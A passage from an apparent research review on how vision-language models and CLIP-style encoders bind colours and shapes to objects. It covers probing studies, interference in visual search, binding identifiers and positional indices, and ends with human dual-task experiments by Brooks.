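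The evidence is weaker for other models. LLaVA-1.5 had correlations of 0.83 and 0.56, and Gemma 3 12B only 0.62 and 0.46. Based on the squared correlations, the compositional pattern accounts for 86 percent of the variation in Qwen but 38 percent in Gemma. Savietto and colleagues found a much cleaner separation of colour and shape in the same Gemma model, possibly because they used a different method. They measured activity where the image enters the language model and removed what all images have in common, while Haputhanthri and colleagues averaged over the model's layers.

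Haputhanthri and colleagues also measured where Qwen's attention went during a search. Every image contained the target and 49 distractors, split about equally between those that shared the target's colour, those that shared its shape and those that shared neither. The distractors that shared a feature received more attention than those that shared neither. Since the number of objects never changed, it cannot explain the difference.

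The researchers conclude that binding errors come from attentional interference between overlapping representations. But the measurement is correlational, and a system that searched without errors might show the same pattern. For example, someone looking for a yellow square benefits from looking at yellow things and ignoring blue ones, as the people in Zhang and colleagues' study apparently did. To link the pattern to errors, researchers would have to show that the model answers wrongly more often when a distractor draws more attention, or that reducing this attention corrects the answer. Training the model to point to objects one at a time did reduce attention to distractors, but it also changed much else.

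In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) provide more direct causal evidence from the earlier model Qwen2-VL. They found that it retrieves an object's features using an internal marker of the object's position. When they swapped the markers of two objects, the model reported the other object's colour, with success rates of 93 to 99 percent. They also traced binding errors to failures of this mechanism, and corrected some of the errors by intervening on the mechanism's output. Overlap may therefore cause errors when the model works out which object to look up, as well as when it encodes the objects.

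### How the strongest models do now

The visual search results from 2024 no longer hold for the best models. In *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, Wick (2026) asked models to find a red T among red Ls and black Ts. With 32 letters, GPT-4o was right 50 percent of the time and the small reasoning model o4-mini 54 percent, which is about chance. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were right 98 percent of the time.

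Even the weaker models erred mostly by missing targets, not by making binding errors. A model that joined the red of an L to the shape of a black T would report a red T that wasn't there, but the rate of such false alarms was close to zero. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite with a similar mixture of distractors, so whether models tend to miss targets or report absent ones may depend on the model and the wording of the question.

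GPT-5.5 seems to have avoided errors by reasoning more. It generated about five more reasoning tokens for each letter added to a display that contained a target, but almost no extra tokens when the target had a unique colour. Blurring the letters moderately did not make the search take more reasoning, so small print was not the main reason for the extra tokens. Claude Opus 4.8 reasoned very little and was just as accurate.

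Claude did fail on a simpler task. When shown only vertical bars and asked whether one was tilted, it answered correctly on 51 of 100 trials. The images contained no tilt that it could have attached to the wrong bar, so a model can report something absent without recombining anything. This is another reason to be careful about treating every false report as an illusory conjunction.

Current models are far from perfect on harder images. *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (2026) reports scores on PerceptionBench, which tests different perceptual abilities.

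| Model | Counting | Attributes of objects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.4% | 62.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.7% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.9% | 61.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 52.9% | 60.9% |

*HumanSightBench* (2026), which includes GPT-6 Astra, is harder still. GPT-6 Astra ranked first outright in 11 of the benchmark's 21 abilities, but no model got more than 27.5 percent of the counting questions right, and counting improved little as overall scores rose. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) also found large errors with simple images. Depending on the condition, Claude Sonnet 5 gave the exact number for 58 to 80 percent of dot arrays with fewer than 60 dots, and for 21 to 25 percent of photographs with 8 to 80 objects. Dots in an array have hardly any features to recombine, so better binding alone would not fix these errors.

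Mundra, Mondal and colleagues (2026), in *What do MLLMs know about "Waldo"?*, come closest to testing binding in realistic scenes. Each of their questions is about one object, such as a particular plant on a crowded shelf, with an average of about 48 others of its kind around it. The models included GPT-5 and versions of Gemini, Qwen and InternVL. On real images, the best scores were about 53 percent for attributes and 57 percent for counting.

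Part of the difficulty was finding the right object from a long description. When the researchers marked the target in the image, attribute scores rose by about 15 points on average. Graying out or removing distractors raised them further. This shows that distractors cause errors, but removing similar objects reduces both overlap and the number of objects, as splitting the image did in the 2024 analogy task, so their effects can't be separated.

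### Interference against a limit on number

Interference predicts two results that a limit depending only on the number of objects cannot explain. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the same models answering the same question rarely went wrong with 256 objects when the target had a unique colour, but often went wrong in large displays when it did not. In the open models, errors increased with how similar the closest distractor was to the target, across images designed to vary overlap and the number of objects separately.

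A stronger rival explanation is that a model can tell apart only a limited number of objects. Such a limit would not affect searches for a unique colour, and it could explain why models miscount dots and identical shapes. If the limit is also lower when objects are alike, this explanation is hardly a rival, because it describes a form of interference between whole objects. It would still differ from the claim that a model assigns one object's features to another. Most of the evidence cannot separate these two kinds of interference, because missed targets, wrong counts and edit distances do not show whether a model recombined features.

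The evidence for interference is therefore good in general but weaker for binding errors. The compositional structure found inside the open models makes recombination possible, and the extra errors with blue circles could come from recombination or from a default answer. Settling this would require keeping the number of objects fixed, varying their overlap, and comparing how often models assign an object a feature from another object with how often they assign it one that appears nowhere in the image.

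## Is the binding information lost, or present and unread?

Suppose a model reports a red circle when the square was red. If the model blurred the two objects together in a common code, the pairing of red with square should be missing from that code, or at least degraded. If one component still holds the pairing but the component that produces the answer cannot use it, the failure looks more like a poor connection between parts. The model's answer could be the same in both cases, but its internal activity should differ.

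No later stage of a model can recover information that an earlier one has lost, so if researchers find the pairing at a late stage, every stage it passed through must have kept it. Finding the pairing at an early stage does not show that it survived to the end.

### How probes work and where they mislead

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's internal activity without changing the network. To test whether an image encoder registers the colour of a cube, they collect the encoder's activation vectors for many scenes, label each vector with the cube's true colour, and train the probe to predict the label. They then test the probe on new scenes. The simplest kind is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries for each colour and picks the colour with the highest total.

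In a scene with a red cube and a blue sphere, a probe that could detect only which two colours were present would get the cube's colour right about half the time. The baseline for such a test is therefore about 50 percent, rather than the 12.5 percent expected from blind guessing among eight possible colours. Only accuracy well above 50 percent is evidence that the vector contains the pairing of colour and shape.

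Even a perfect probe doesn't show that the model uses the decoded information, as Savietto and colleagues' colour classifiers illustrated. A powerful probe may also do the binding itself, since a good enough classifier could recover every pairing from an image's raw pixels, before any network has bound anything. When a probe fails, the information may still be present in a form too complicated for that probe to extract.

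### CLIP's images and captions

When CLIP matches images to captions, it behaves like a "bag of words" in that it seems to treat a scene as an unordered list of features. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, asked whether the pairing of attributes with objects is missing from CLIP's image and caption vectors or only from the comparison between them. Using synthetic scenes with two objects, they tested whether CLIP could pick the correct caption over one with the attributes swapped, and whether separate probes could identify a given object's attribute from the image vector alone or the caption vector alone.

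| Scenes | CLIP choosing a caption | Probe on image vector | Probe on caption vector | CLIP choosing a caption, with a linear map added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured solids (CLEVR) | 58% | 96% | 100% | 95% |
| Animals, with attributes tied to position (PUG:SPAR) | 53% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Animals, with attributes in any position (PUG:SPARE) | 50% | 95% | 100% | 94% |

CLIP chose captions at close to the chance rate of 50 percent, while the probes were nearly always right. As a control, the researchers trained encoders to register every attribute without linking attributes to objects. Probes on these encoders scored 66 percent for images and 85 percent for captions. Both scores are above the 50 percent that a bare list of features allows, so the control encoders evidently kept some information about which attributes belonged to which objects, although their training did not require it.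 Probes on CLIP's image vectors still scored about 30 points higher than probes on the control image encoders.

The last column is stronger evidence than the probes. Koishigarina and colleagues trained a single matrix, A, to transform the caption vector before the comparison:

score = image · (A × caption)

Both encoders stayed unchanged. If the image vector had held only a list of features, it would have been the same for a scene and for a version with the features swapped between objects, and no change to the captions could have made CLIP choose correctly for both. The image vector must therefore have already held the pairing of features, in a form that did not match the captions.

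The gains were smaller on photographs. Accuracy rose from 63 to 69 percent on one test of attributes and from 62 to 74 percent on another test with swapped captions. Retraining all of CLIP's weights on similar examples raised accuracy only slightly more, to 71 and 75 percent. The encoders may lose some pairings in real images, or the training captions, made by shuffling nouns and adjectives, may not have resembled the test captions closely enough.

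The researchers also adapted the search task from Campbell and colleagues. A linear classifier used the image vector to detect a red sphere among green spheres and red cubes. Its accuracy stayed above 80 percent with up to 35 objects, whereas matching the image to captions worked no better than chance. They argue that a list of features would hardly change when a red sphere appeared. But a list that included counts would change, because there are exactly as many red things as cubes without the target, and the target adds a red thing without adding a cube. A classifier could detect this imbalance without information about pairing, so the two-object probes are better evidence.

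Those probes' accuracy on image vectors fell from about 90 percent with two objects to about 60 percent with many, while their accuracy on caption vectors stayed above 80 percent. Adding objects degrades the pairing in the image vector itself, as we would expect if the objects interfere in a shared code. But adding objects also makes them more likely to hide one another, and this experiment did not separate the two effects.

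### Why the two encoders do not match

In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) offer an explanation for the mismatch. They first found that CLIP's vector for a scene is close to the sum of one vector for each object:

scene ≈ (red cube) + (blue sphere)

Such sums accounted for 90 to 92 percent of the variation in caption vectors and 75 to 84 percent in image vectors. When the researchers took a scene's vector, subtracted the vector for one object and added the vector for another, the result behaved almost exactly like the vector for a scene with the second object in place of the first.

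So CLIP adds its object vectors together in the same units, yet the sum preserves which features belong to which object. This is possible because the vector for a red cube contains more than the vectors for red and cube. When Uselis and colleagues subtracted the parts of the image vectors that stood for separate features, probe accuracy fell from 94 to 5 percent for features, but only from 96 to 85 percent for whole objects. The pairing seems to lie in the remainder, which is specific to each combination of features.

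The researchers found no simple rule for this remainder. They trained small networks to predict a scene's vector from a list of its objects' colours and shapes, then tested them on combinations left out of training. The predicted vectors usually contained the right features, but for image encoders they contained the right objects less than 20 percent of the time. Uselis and colleagues call the mapping from features to vectors the binding function, and conclude that CLIP's is too complex to generalise. On their account, the image encoder and the text encoder each memorised how to represent particular combinations, and nothing required them to do so in the same way.

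That account can still be true even though one matrix repaired the matching. The coloured solids come in only eight colours and three shapes, which makes 24 combinations, and the matrix had about 590,000 adjustable numbers, enough to learn a separate correction for each combination. Testing the matrix on combinations left out of its training would show whether the two encoders differ by a general rule or case by case.

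Encoding a scene in one vector does not have to produce the mismatch. Uselis and colleagues trained pairs of encoders from scratch on artificial scenes and tested them on objects absent from training. With 400 possible objects, the models needed training on about half of them to identify the rest reliably. With 125,000 possible objects, accuracy rose from below chance to nearly perfect as the share used in training increased from 30 to 40 percent. The models that generalised best combined features by multiplying them, much as vector symbolic architectures do.

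These results make it harder to infer a compositional code from binding errors. CLIP's remainder is partly conjunctive, since it depends on the particular combination, but CLIP still makes binding errors when matching images to captions. A code for each combination prevents such errors only if the component that reads it uses the same code.

### How much of the pairing one vector holds

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, set out to measure how much information about pairing a representation contains. They write O for the full list of which possible objects are present in a scene and which are absent, and Z for the model's representation of the scene. Then

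binding information = H(O) − H(O | Z)

where H(O) is the uncertainty about the list before anyone looks at the representation, and H(O | Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Both are in bits. Suppose a scene is equally likely to contain a red square and a green circle or a red circle and a green square. The uncertainty is then one bit. A plain sum of features is the same for both scenes, so it has zero bits of binding information, while a sum of tensor products has the full bit.

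Their main test used crowded images, each containing 18 objects drawn from the 36 combinations of six colours and six shapes. The uncertainty about which objects were present was 39.9 bits. The model was DINOv2-Large, an image encoder trained on images without captions. Like many such encoders, it produces a vector for each patch of the image and a summary vector for the whole image.

| What the probe received | Type of probe | Binding information found | Share of the total |
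|---|---|---|---|
| Summary vector | linear | 5.7 bits | 14.3% |
| Summary vector | quadratic, which multiplies pairs of entries | 17.9 bits | 44.9% |
| Summary vector | deep network | 19.4 bits | 48.5% |
| All patch vectors | attention | 36.8 bits | 92.2% |

The linear probe missed more than two thirds of what the deep network found, which shows how misleading a simple probe can be. The 48.5 percent figure is therefore a lower bound, since a better probe might find more. But the deep network had about 46 times as many parameters as the quadratic probe and found only 1.5 extra bits, so it seems unlikely that much more information remains undetected.

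The patch vectors contain nearly all the pairings, while the summary vector, which has to hold all 18 objects at once, contains about half. This is the clearest sign of loss in a shared code. In a related test with a version of CLIP, Huang and colleagues could recover a smaller share of the pairings as the scenes drew on more colours and shapes. However, part of the loss has to do with image detail rather than overlap. A version of CLIP with higher-resolution input kept 56 percent of the pairing information beyond what the features alone explained, compared with 48 percent for the standard version.

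The 92 percent for the patch vectors shows only that the encoder preserves the pairings, not that it has worked them out, because the image itself contains all 39.9 bits by this definition. The probe nearly always drew on the patch where the object was, and a patch on a red square can contain both red and square without risk of confusion with a green circle elsewhere. The losses in the summary vector can explain CLIP's errors in crowded scenes, but not those of most vision-language models, which pass the patch vectors to their language model.

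### Which patches belong to the same object

An object that covers many patches raises a different problem, because the model has to register that the patches belong together. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to judge from the vectors of two patches whether both came from the same object. Always answering "different" would be right 72.6 percent of the time. The best probe reached 90.2 percent on DINOv2-Large and 82.9 percent on CLIP, but only 76.3 percent on MAE, an encoder that learns by filling in missing parts of images. These encoders have much the same design, so whether they learn to group patches must depend largely on their training.

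Besides probing for the signal, Li and colleagues disrupted it by taking the part of each patch's vector that indicated which object the patch belonged to and shuffling these parts among the patches. The overlap score of a network that used the vectors to outline individual objects then fell from 35 to 28 percent, and DINOv2 did worse on its own training objective. This is some evidence that the model relies on the signal, although the researchers do not claim a causal link to performance on other tasks.

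They also found that the signal can disappear inside a single encoder. One test image contained two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. The probe distinguished the objects increasingly well in the middle layers, but in the later layers it treated all the red cars as one object, as information about position faded. This looks like the trade-off Frankland and colleagues describe between generalising and telling similar items apart. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026) adds that the signal weakens with the distance between two patches and tends to group separate objects of the same class.

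None of this shows whether a colour stays with its shape. A model could represent exactly which patches make up the circle and still retrieve its colour from the wrong place. But a model that merges its representations of two cars can't keep a feature of one from being assigned to the other, so this kind of loss could lead to binding errors between objects of the same type.

### Language models that overlook their encoders

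In a full vision-language model, the language model has to use what the image encoder provides. Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, compared image encoders with the full models built on them on six visual tasks. One task was to find which of four points in a second image matched a point marked in the first. Choosing the point whose vector in the encoder DINOv2 was most similar to that of the marked point gave the correct answer 82 percent of the time. A language model connected to the same encoder was correct 17 percent of the time, below the 25 percent expected from guessing. In judging which of two objects was closer to the camera, the encoder scored 89 percent and the full model 65 percent.

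The information was still present in the language model. The direct comparison worked about as well on vectors from the connecting network and most of the language model's layers as it did on the encoder's. Adjusting the prompt barely helped, and on most tasks, training the language model further helped more than training the encoder or the connecting network further. The models' choices also resembled those they made when the image was blank, so they may have been relying on patterns learned from text.

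This is a clear case of unread information, but it is limited as evidence about binding. The tasks concern depth, matching points, artistic style and the like, not which colour goes with which shape. The test is also somewhat unfair to the language model, which had to find the marked points itself, whereas Fu and colleagues supplied their locations for the direct comparison. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) reports a similar gap on simple geometric tasks, where linear probes on two encoders were right at least 99.47 percent of the time but the full models did poorly. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) suggests that such gaps arise partly because models compare shapes much better when the shapes have names. Teaching a model arbitrary names for unfamiliar shapes closed much of the difference.

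The connection is not always poor. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) restricted the exchange of information between patches in the encoder's output and found that the language model could largely compensate.

Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, address the question about binding more directly. They asked two models for the colour, material or shape of an object in photographs that contained, on average, more than 17 objects. When a model answered wrongly, they probed the positions in the language model that corresponded to the object for evidence of both the object and its correct attribute. They found evidence of both in 84 percent of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70 percent of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's.

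Because the probe can detect evidence that isn't there, they also calculated a lower bound. They blurred the object with noise and measured how often the probe then found nothing:

unread share ≥ 1 − (rate of finding nothing in the original) / (rate of finding nothing with noise)

For LLaVA, the probe found no evidence in about 16 percent of the errors, which gave a lower bound of 77.5 percent on the share of errors where the evidence was present. For Qwen, the lower bound was 61 percent. The calculation assumes that when the evidence is missing, the probe finds nothing at least as often as it does with the noisy images. If the probe gives more false positives than it does with those images, the true shares could be lower than these bounds.

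The researchers then increased the attention from the text positions to the object's region. This corrected 25 percent of the errors where the probe had found evidence and 12 percent of those where it had not. The difference supports their diagnosis that the evidence was present but unread. However, three quarters of the errors where the probe had found evidence remained, so directing attention to the right region is evidently not always enough. *Seeing but Not Believing* also reports that models often attend to the right region even when they answer wrongly.

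Veikherman and colleagues did not check whether the wrong answers were attributes of other objects in the image, so it is unclear how many were binding errors. They also left out images with several objects of the same kind but different attributes, such as a red car and a blue car, where mix-ups might be most common.

### Loss and disconnection in one model

CLIP shows both kinds of failure. With two objects, its image vector preserves the pairing of attributes with objects almost perfectly, and errors arise because the caption vector encodes that pairing differently. With many objects, the image vector also loses part of the pairing, which no adjustment to the captions could restore. A full vision-language model might fail in both ways if its encoder merged two similar cars in its later layers and its language model then misread the remaining information.

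Treisman and Zeki describe a separation between colour and shape, but CLIP's image encoder joins the two, and the disconnection is between that encoder and the text encoder. CLIP as a whole lacks access unity for the pairing of colour and shape because its comparison of image and text cannot use that pairing, but this is only weak evidence against unity within either encoder.

Information that seems unread may also be lost later, through interference. Suppose the patches correctly pair green with circle and red with square, but attention retrieves a mixture of the two colours, as in the earlier example of a network with slots, and the model answers "red" for the circle. A probe on the patches would show the pairing intact, so the error would look like a failure to use it, but a probe at the answering position would show the two colours mixed in the same units. The errors that Assouel and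 colleagues traced to faulty position markers could arise this way.

Veikherman and colleagues probed only the image positions, so their results can't distinguish interference during retrieval from a failure to retrieve the binding information at all. Probing the answer position on trials where the model errs would help. If the colours of other objects in the scene are represented unusually strongly there, and absent colours are not, the pairing was lost through interference during retrieval. If the correct colour is as strong and unmixed as on successful trials, the fault lies in how the model turns that information into an answer.

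## What exactly is shared inside a transformer

A transformer has a separate vector at each token position, so two objects can share a medium in one sense and not in another. At least three senses matter here:

- A summed vector: the system adds the objects together in one vector, as in red + square + green + circle.
- A common format: each object has its own vectors, but the same direction stands for red in all of them.
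- A common search: one operation, attention, looks through the vectors of all the objects to find what it needs.

A medium is a set of units or directions, and whether two objects share one in a transformer can depend on which we count. Qwen2.5-VL 7B, one of the models Savietto and colleagues studied, turns a 448-by-448-pixel image into 256 vectors with 3,584 entries each. Any two objects in the image share a medium if we count directions, because all 256 vectors use the same 3,584 dimensions. But if we count units, the image takes up 917,504 separate numbers, and objects at different positions may not share any of them.

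### Following two objects through a model

Suppose the image shows a red square on the left and a green circle on the right, each 56 pixels wide and aligned with the patch grid. Each patch is 28 pixels wide, so each object covers four positions, and the other 248 positions contain only background. The image encoder may add some information about the red to the circle's vectors, but no single vector has to represent both objects.

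The two objects share a format. Savietto and colleagues used the same two colour directions at every position in the image in their steering experiments, which would not have worked if red had a different direction at each position.

Now a user asks what colour the circle is. At the position where the model has to answer, attention computes a query, a vector that represents what to look for. It compares the query with a second vector, the key, at every earlier position, and gives each position a score for how well the two match. It then retrieves a weighted average of a third set of vectors, the values, which contain the content to pass on. The weights come from the scores:

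weight of a position = e^score / (sum of e^score over all positions)

If we treat each object as one position and ignore the background, only the difference between the two scores matters.

| Score of the circle | Score of the square | What attention retrieves | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 98% green, 2% red | green |
| 2 | 1 | 73% green, 27% red | green |
| 1 | 2 | 27% green, 73% red | red |
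| 0 | 4 | 2% green, 98% red | red |

The vectors for the two objects are the same in all four cases, so they are intact even when the answer is wrong. With scores of 1 and 2, the colours mix in a summed vector at the answering position. With scores of 0 and 4, there is almost no mixing, and the model retrieves the colour of the wrong object. Similar objects make both mistakes more likely because their keys also partly match the query, and Haputhanthri and colleagues found that attention goes to distractors that resemble the target.

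A pooled image embedding, such as CLIP's, is a summed vector. CLIP compares this whole vector with a caption, so it doesn't search among the objects. An ordinary VLM has a common format and a common search. It has summed vectors only in some places, such as a patch that covers parts of two objects or a position where attention has mixed the information it retrieved.

Savietto and colleagues attribute binding errors to vectors that "clash within a shared latent space". This is literally true of a pooled embedding. In an ordinary VLM, two similar vectors at different positions do not interfere with each other until attention combines them or has to select between them.

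### Binding identifiers in language models

A model that stores things in separate vectors needs some way to tell which of them belong together. The colour and shape of a small object may share a position, but in text, related words are usually at different positions. For example, a language model may read that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that the model adds a marker, which they called a binding ID, to the vectors of each pair:

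Alice + n₁, France + c₁
Bob + n₂, Thailand + c₂

The markers depend on the order of the pairs, not on who or what is in them. To answer where Bob lives, the model finds the country whose marker corresponds to Bob's and outputs that country's capital.

Feng and Steinhardt tested this on the language model LLaMA 30B by swapping the markers. They could not measure c₁ or c₂ directly, so they estimated the difference between them. In each of 500 samples, they subtracted the vector for the first country from the vector for the second, then averaged the results. The countries cancel out in the average, which leaves c₂ − c₁. Adding this difference to the vector for France and subtracting it from the vector for Thailand swaps the countries' markers.

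| Markers swapped | Country that goes with Alice's marker | Correct about the first person | Correct about the second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | France | 99% | 100% |
| The countries' | Thailand | 0% | 3% |
| The names' | Thailand | 0% | 1% |
| Both | France | 97% | 99% |

An answer counts as correct here if it matches the original text. Guessing between the two cities would give 50 percent, so a score near zero means the model consistently named the other person's city. Swapping both sets of markers made them match again, and the errors disappeared. With random vectors of the same length, accuracy stayed at 97 percent or above.

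Feng and Steinhardt thus produced binding errors on almost every trial without changing the parts of the vectors that stand for people or countries. The markers were also not simply a record of where the words stood in the text, because the answers hardly changed when the researchers switched the apparent positions of the two names and left the markers alone.

The markers behave like a small shared medium, because markers that are too close together interfere and the model uses one set of marker directions for very different content. When Feng and Steinhardt gave both pairs nearly the same marker, the model did no better than guessing, and its accuracy recovered as they moved the markers apart. Markers taken from sentences about coloured shapes also worked for people and cities. With three pairs, they gave 71 percent accuracy, compared with 88 percent for markers from the people-and-cities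 task itself and 31 percent for random directions.

Some tasks work without separate markers to match. In a multiple-choice test, the model Tulu 13B put each option's letter directly into the vectors at the end of that option's text.

### Retrieval from longer lists

Feng and Steinhardt used only two or three pairs in most of their tests. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) used lists of up to 20 groups of related words. They found that language models combine a positional clue (which group in the list to look at), a lexical clue (which word the question mentions) and a reflexive clue (a direct pointer to the answer).

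The researchers separate the clues by making them disagree. Suppose a model reads that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and has to say what Tim loves. In a second run, it reads that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and has to say what Ann loves. Just before the model retrieves its answer, the researchers copy the vector at the final position from the second run into the first.

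| Clue the model follows | What the copied vector points to | Answer from the first text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | the second pair | jam |
| Lexical | Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | pie | pie |

If the copied vector has no effect, the model still answers "tea".

The model needs the reflexive clue because each position can draw only on earlier ones. In "Tim loves tea", the vector for Tim cannot contain anything about tea, so a question about who loves tea has no match at Tim's position. The vector for tea therefore has to contain a pointer back to Tim.

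Gur-Arieh and colleagues found a similar mixture in nine models with between 2 and 72 billion parameters. The positional clue dominates at the beginning and end of a list. In the middle of a list of 20 groups, it accounts for only about 20 percent of a model's behaviour. The other answers follow one of the other two clues or come from a group near the one the positional clue indicates. As the list grew from 3 to 20 groups, the positional clue became less reliable in the middle. Padding the shorter lists with filler sentences made little difference, so the number of groups matters more than the length of the text.

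They summarised the mixture in a formula:

score of a group = bell curve around the indicated position + bonus for the lexical match + bonus for the reflexive match

The bell curve is narrow near the ends of the list and wide in the middle. The formula's predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to Gemma 2 2B's answers, where 1 means identical. A rule that always picks the exact position scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for treating all groups as equally likely.

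A wide bell curve makes a model likely to confuse neighbouring items in a list, much as people confuse neighbouring letters. The model can retrieve from the wrong position even when the contents of the groups are perfectly distinct. But the experiments show only how retrieval can fail, not how often it does, because the researchers made the clues conflict. In ordinary text the clues agree, and when the researchers made the positional clue agree with one of the others, the model consistently found the right item.

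In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) measured how accuracy changes with the number of objects. They trained a small transformer on texts that matched colours to shapes and shapes to labelled items, then asked which item went with a given colour. The model learned to rely almost entirely on position. It was always right with up to eight objects, the most it saw in training, but its accuracy averaged 37.2 percent with more than eight.

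The researchers next trained the same model on images of the objects, where order is a poor guide, and then on a mixture of images and text. The model began to match content instead of position, and its accuracy on long text lists rose to 69.5 percent, although it had never seen more than eight objects at once. Part of the gain came from images taking up more positions than short texts. Spreading out the training texts with blank tokens raised the text-only model's accuracy to 57.5 percent.

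The text-only model's accuracy fell as objects were added, largely because its method of finding items did not extend to longer lists. Such a decline is therefore poor evidence that a shared medium is filling up, at least for models tested beyond the range of their training.

### Spatial indices in vision-language models

VLMs also use markers to keep objects apart, but their markers represent places in the image. Assouel and colleagues call them position IDs. Suppose an image contains an orange triangle and a purple triangle, and the model has to complete a sentence that so far mentions only the orange one. Attention consists of many separate searches, called heads, and the researchers traced the task through three groups of them in Qwen2-VL:

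1. At the words "orange triangle", heads in layers 12 to 16 match the description to the image and retrieve that object's position.
2. At the end of the sentence, heads in layers 18 and 19 select the position of the object that the sentence has not yet mentioned.
3. Heads in layers 20 to 27 use this position to retrieve the object's colour and shape.

The vector at the end of the sentence changes accordingly. In layer 19, it reflects the target's position but nothing obvious about its colour or shape. By layer 27, it reflects the colour and shape but no longer clearly separates the positions. The researchers found evidence of the same stages in seven models.

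In the experiment described earlier, Assouel and colleagues swapped the indices of two objects using the same arithmetic as Feng and Steinhardt. They changed only the keys, which attention uses to find an object, and not the values, which contain its colour. The model then made typical binding errors, even though each colour was still at its own position. The swap worked best in the layers that retrieve features and was much less effective in earlier ones.

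They also looked at errors that the model made without intervention. The model had to name the one object that a description of a grid left out. The objects had few features in common in some grids and as many as possible in others. For example, the nine objects in a 3 × 3 grid could be all the combinations of three colours and three shapes. The indices were weaker in the grids with many shared features. The researchers then replaced the layer-18 vector at the end of the sentence with an average from grids with few shared features in which the missing object was in the same place.

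| Grid | Varied objects | Objects with shared features | Shared features, with the index replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 4 × 4 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

The replacement recovered about half of the lost accuracy. Because it was an average over many different objects, it could supply the missing object's location but not its appearance. A good part of the errors therefore came from failing to locate the object, whose features were still available once the model had the right location.

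However, the experiment is less informative about binding errors. The grid contains every combination of its colours and shapes, so even when the model wrongly says "red circle", the grid does contain a red circle. We therefore cannot tell whether the model joined red to the wrong shape or correctly described the wrong object.

It is also unclear why shared features weaken the index. The published version of the paper attributes the failures to interference when the model retrieves positions. If the description mentions a red square, and the image also contains a red circle and a green square, all three objects match to some degree. Attention may then retrieve a mixture of their positions. In that case, similar contents cause the error, but the model mixes the positions rather than the contents.

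The indices also appear in the vectors for the image's background. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, studied images with three objects in a line. They trained probes to tell from an object's vectors whether it came first, second or third. When applied to the background, the same probes picked out strips of the image in line with each object. Swapping the vectors of the left and right objects did not reliably change the model's answers, but swapping the whole strips did.

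Cui and colleagues conclude that most of the information about position comes from the image encoder. When they removed that information, the language model built a weaker index of its own at the objects' positions. In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026), Kang, Chen and colleagues report that VLMs attach locations to the vectors of the words naming the objects, which fits the first stage that Assouel and colleagues describe.

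Strengthening the position signal across whole photographs also corrected 40 percent of Gemma 3 4B's mistakes about whether one object was left of, right of, above or below another, and 55 percent of Qwen2-VL 2B's. Strengthening random directions instead corrected 10 and 13 percent. These results show that the position signal affects judgements about where objects are, but they don't show that it causes illusory conjunctions, in which a model pairs one object's colour with another's shape.

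### What a faulty index does to the argument

The argument for a shared medium goes from binding errors to reusable feature codes, and then to a single medium. The steering experiments directly support reusable codes, since one direction for red works all over the image. But representations can share a format without being held in one undivided store, as in networks with slots. The vectors in a VLM are like slots in this way, though they are not entirely separate, because the encoder spreads layout information into the background.

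A binding error also doesn't imply that the contents ever shared the same units. Even a system with dedicated codes can make retrieval errors, so the argument already had to make an exception for them. The swapping experiments show that this exception applies to real models, which make binding errors when only their indices change.

A defender of the argument can reply that faulty indices also depend on sharing. An index can lead to the wrong object only if both objects have the same kind of index and the same search can reach both. If shared features weaken the index by creating partial matches, the errors also depend on a common code for those features. This reply is a reasonable defence of a common format and search, but it supports access unity more than representational unity, since what the objects share is a process that can retrieve either of them.

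Binding errors suggest an undivided store most strongly in a pooled embedding, but there we already know from the design that the store is undivided. The design of an ordinary VLM doesn't answer the question, but binding errors can occur there even when each object's features remain at that object's own positions, so the errors alone don't show that the store is undivided.

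## Interference between separated systems: divided attention and split brains

Two tasks that disrupt each other may draw on something they share. Psychologists made this inference about people long before anyone made it about neural networks. Patients whose hemispheres have been surgically disconnected allow an unusually strict test of it, because we know in advance that a major connection is missing.

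### Recalling a picture while pointing

In 1968 the psychologist Lee Brooks asked people to picture a line diagram, such as a block capital F, and go round its corners in order. They answered "yes" for each corner at the very top or bottom and "no" for the others. Starting from the bottom left of the F, the correct sequence is three yeses, six noes and a final yes. In another task they remembered a sentence, such as "A bird in the hand is not in the bush", and classified each word as a noun or not.

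Participants said their answers aloud, tapped with one hand for yes and the other for no, or pointed to a Y or an N in each row of a printed sheet. Brooks staggered the letters from row to row, so participants had to look where they were pointing.

| What people were recalling | Speaking | Tapping | Pointing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A line diagram | 11.3 s | 14.1 s | 28.2 s |
| A sentence | 13.8 s | 7.8 s | 9.8 s |

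Pointing took two and a half times as long as speaking when people recalled a diagram, but less time than speaking when they recalled a sentence, so pointing is not simply a slow way to answer. Tapping also uses the hands but caused far less difficulty with the diagrams, so the difficulty probably came from having to look. *Item Concreteness and Spatial Location as Sources of Conflict* (Byrne, 1972) describes the conclusion that recalling a diagram and guiding a hand by eye use the same mechanisms at some level of the nervous system.

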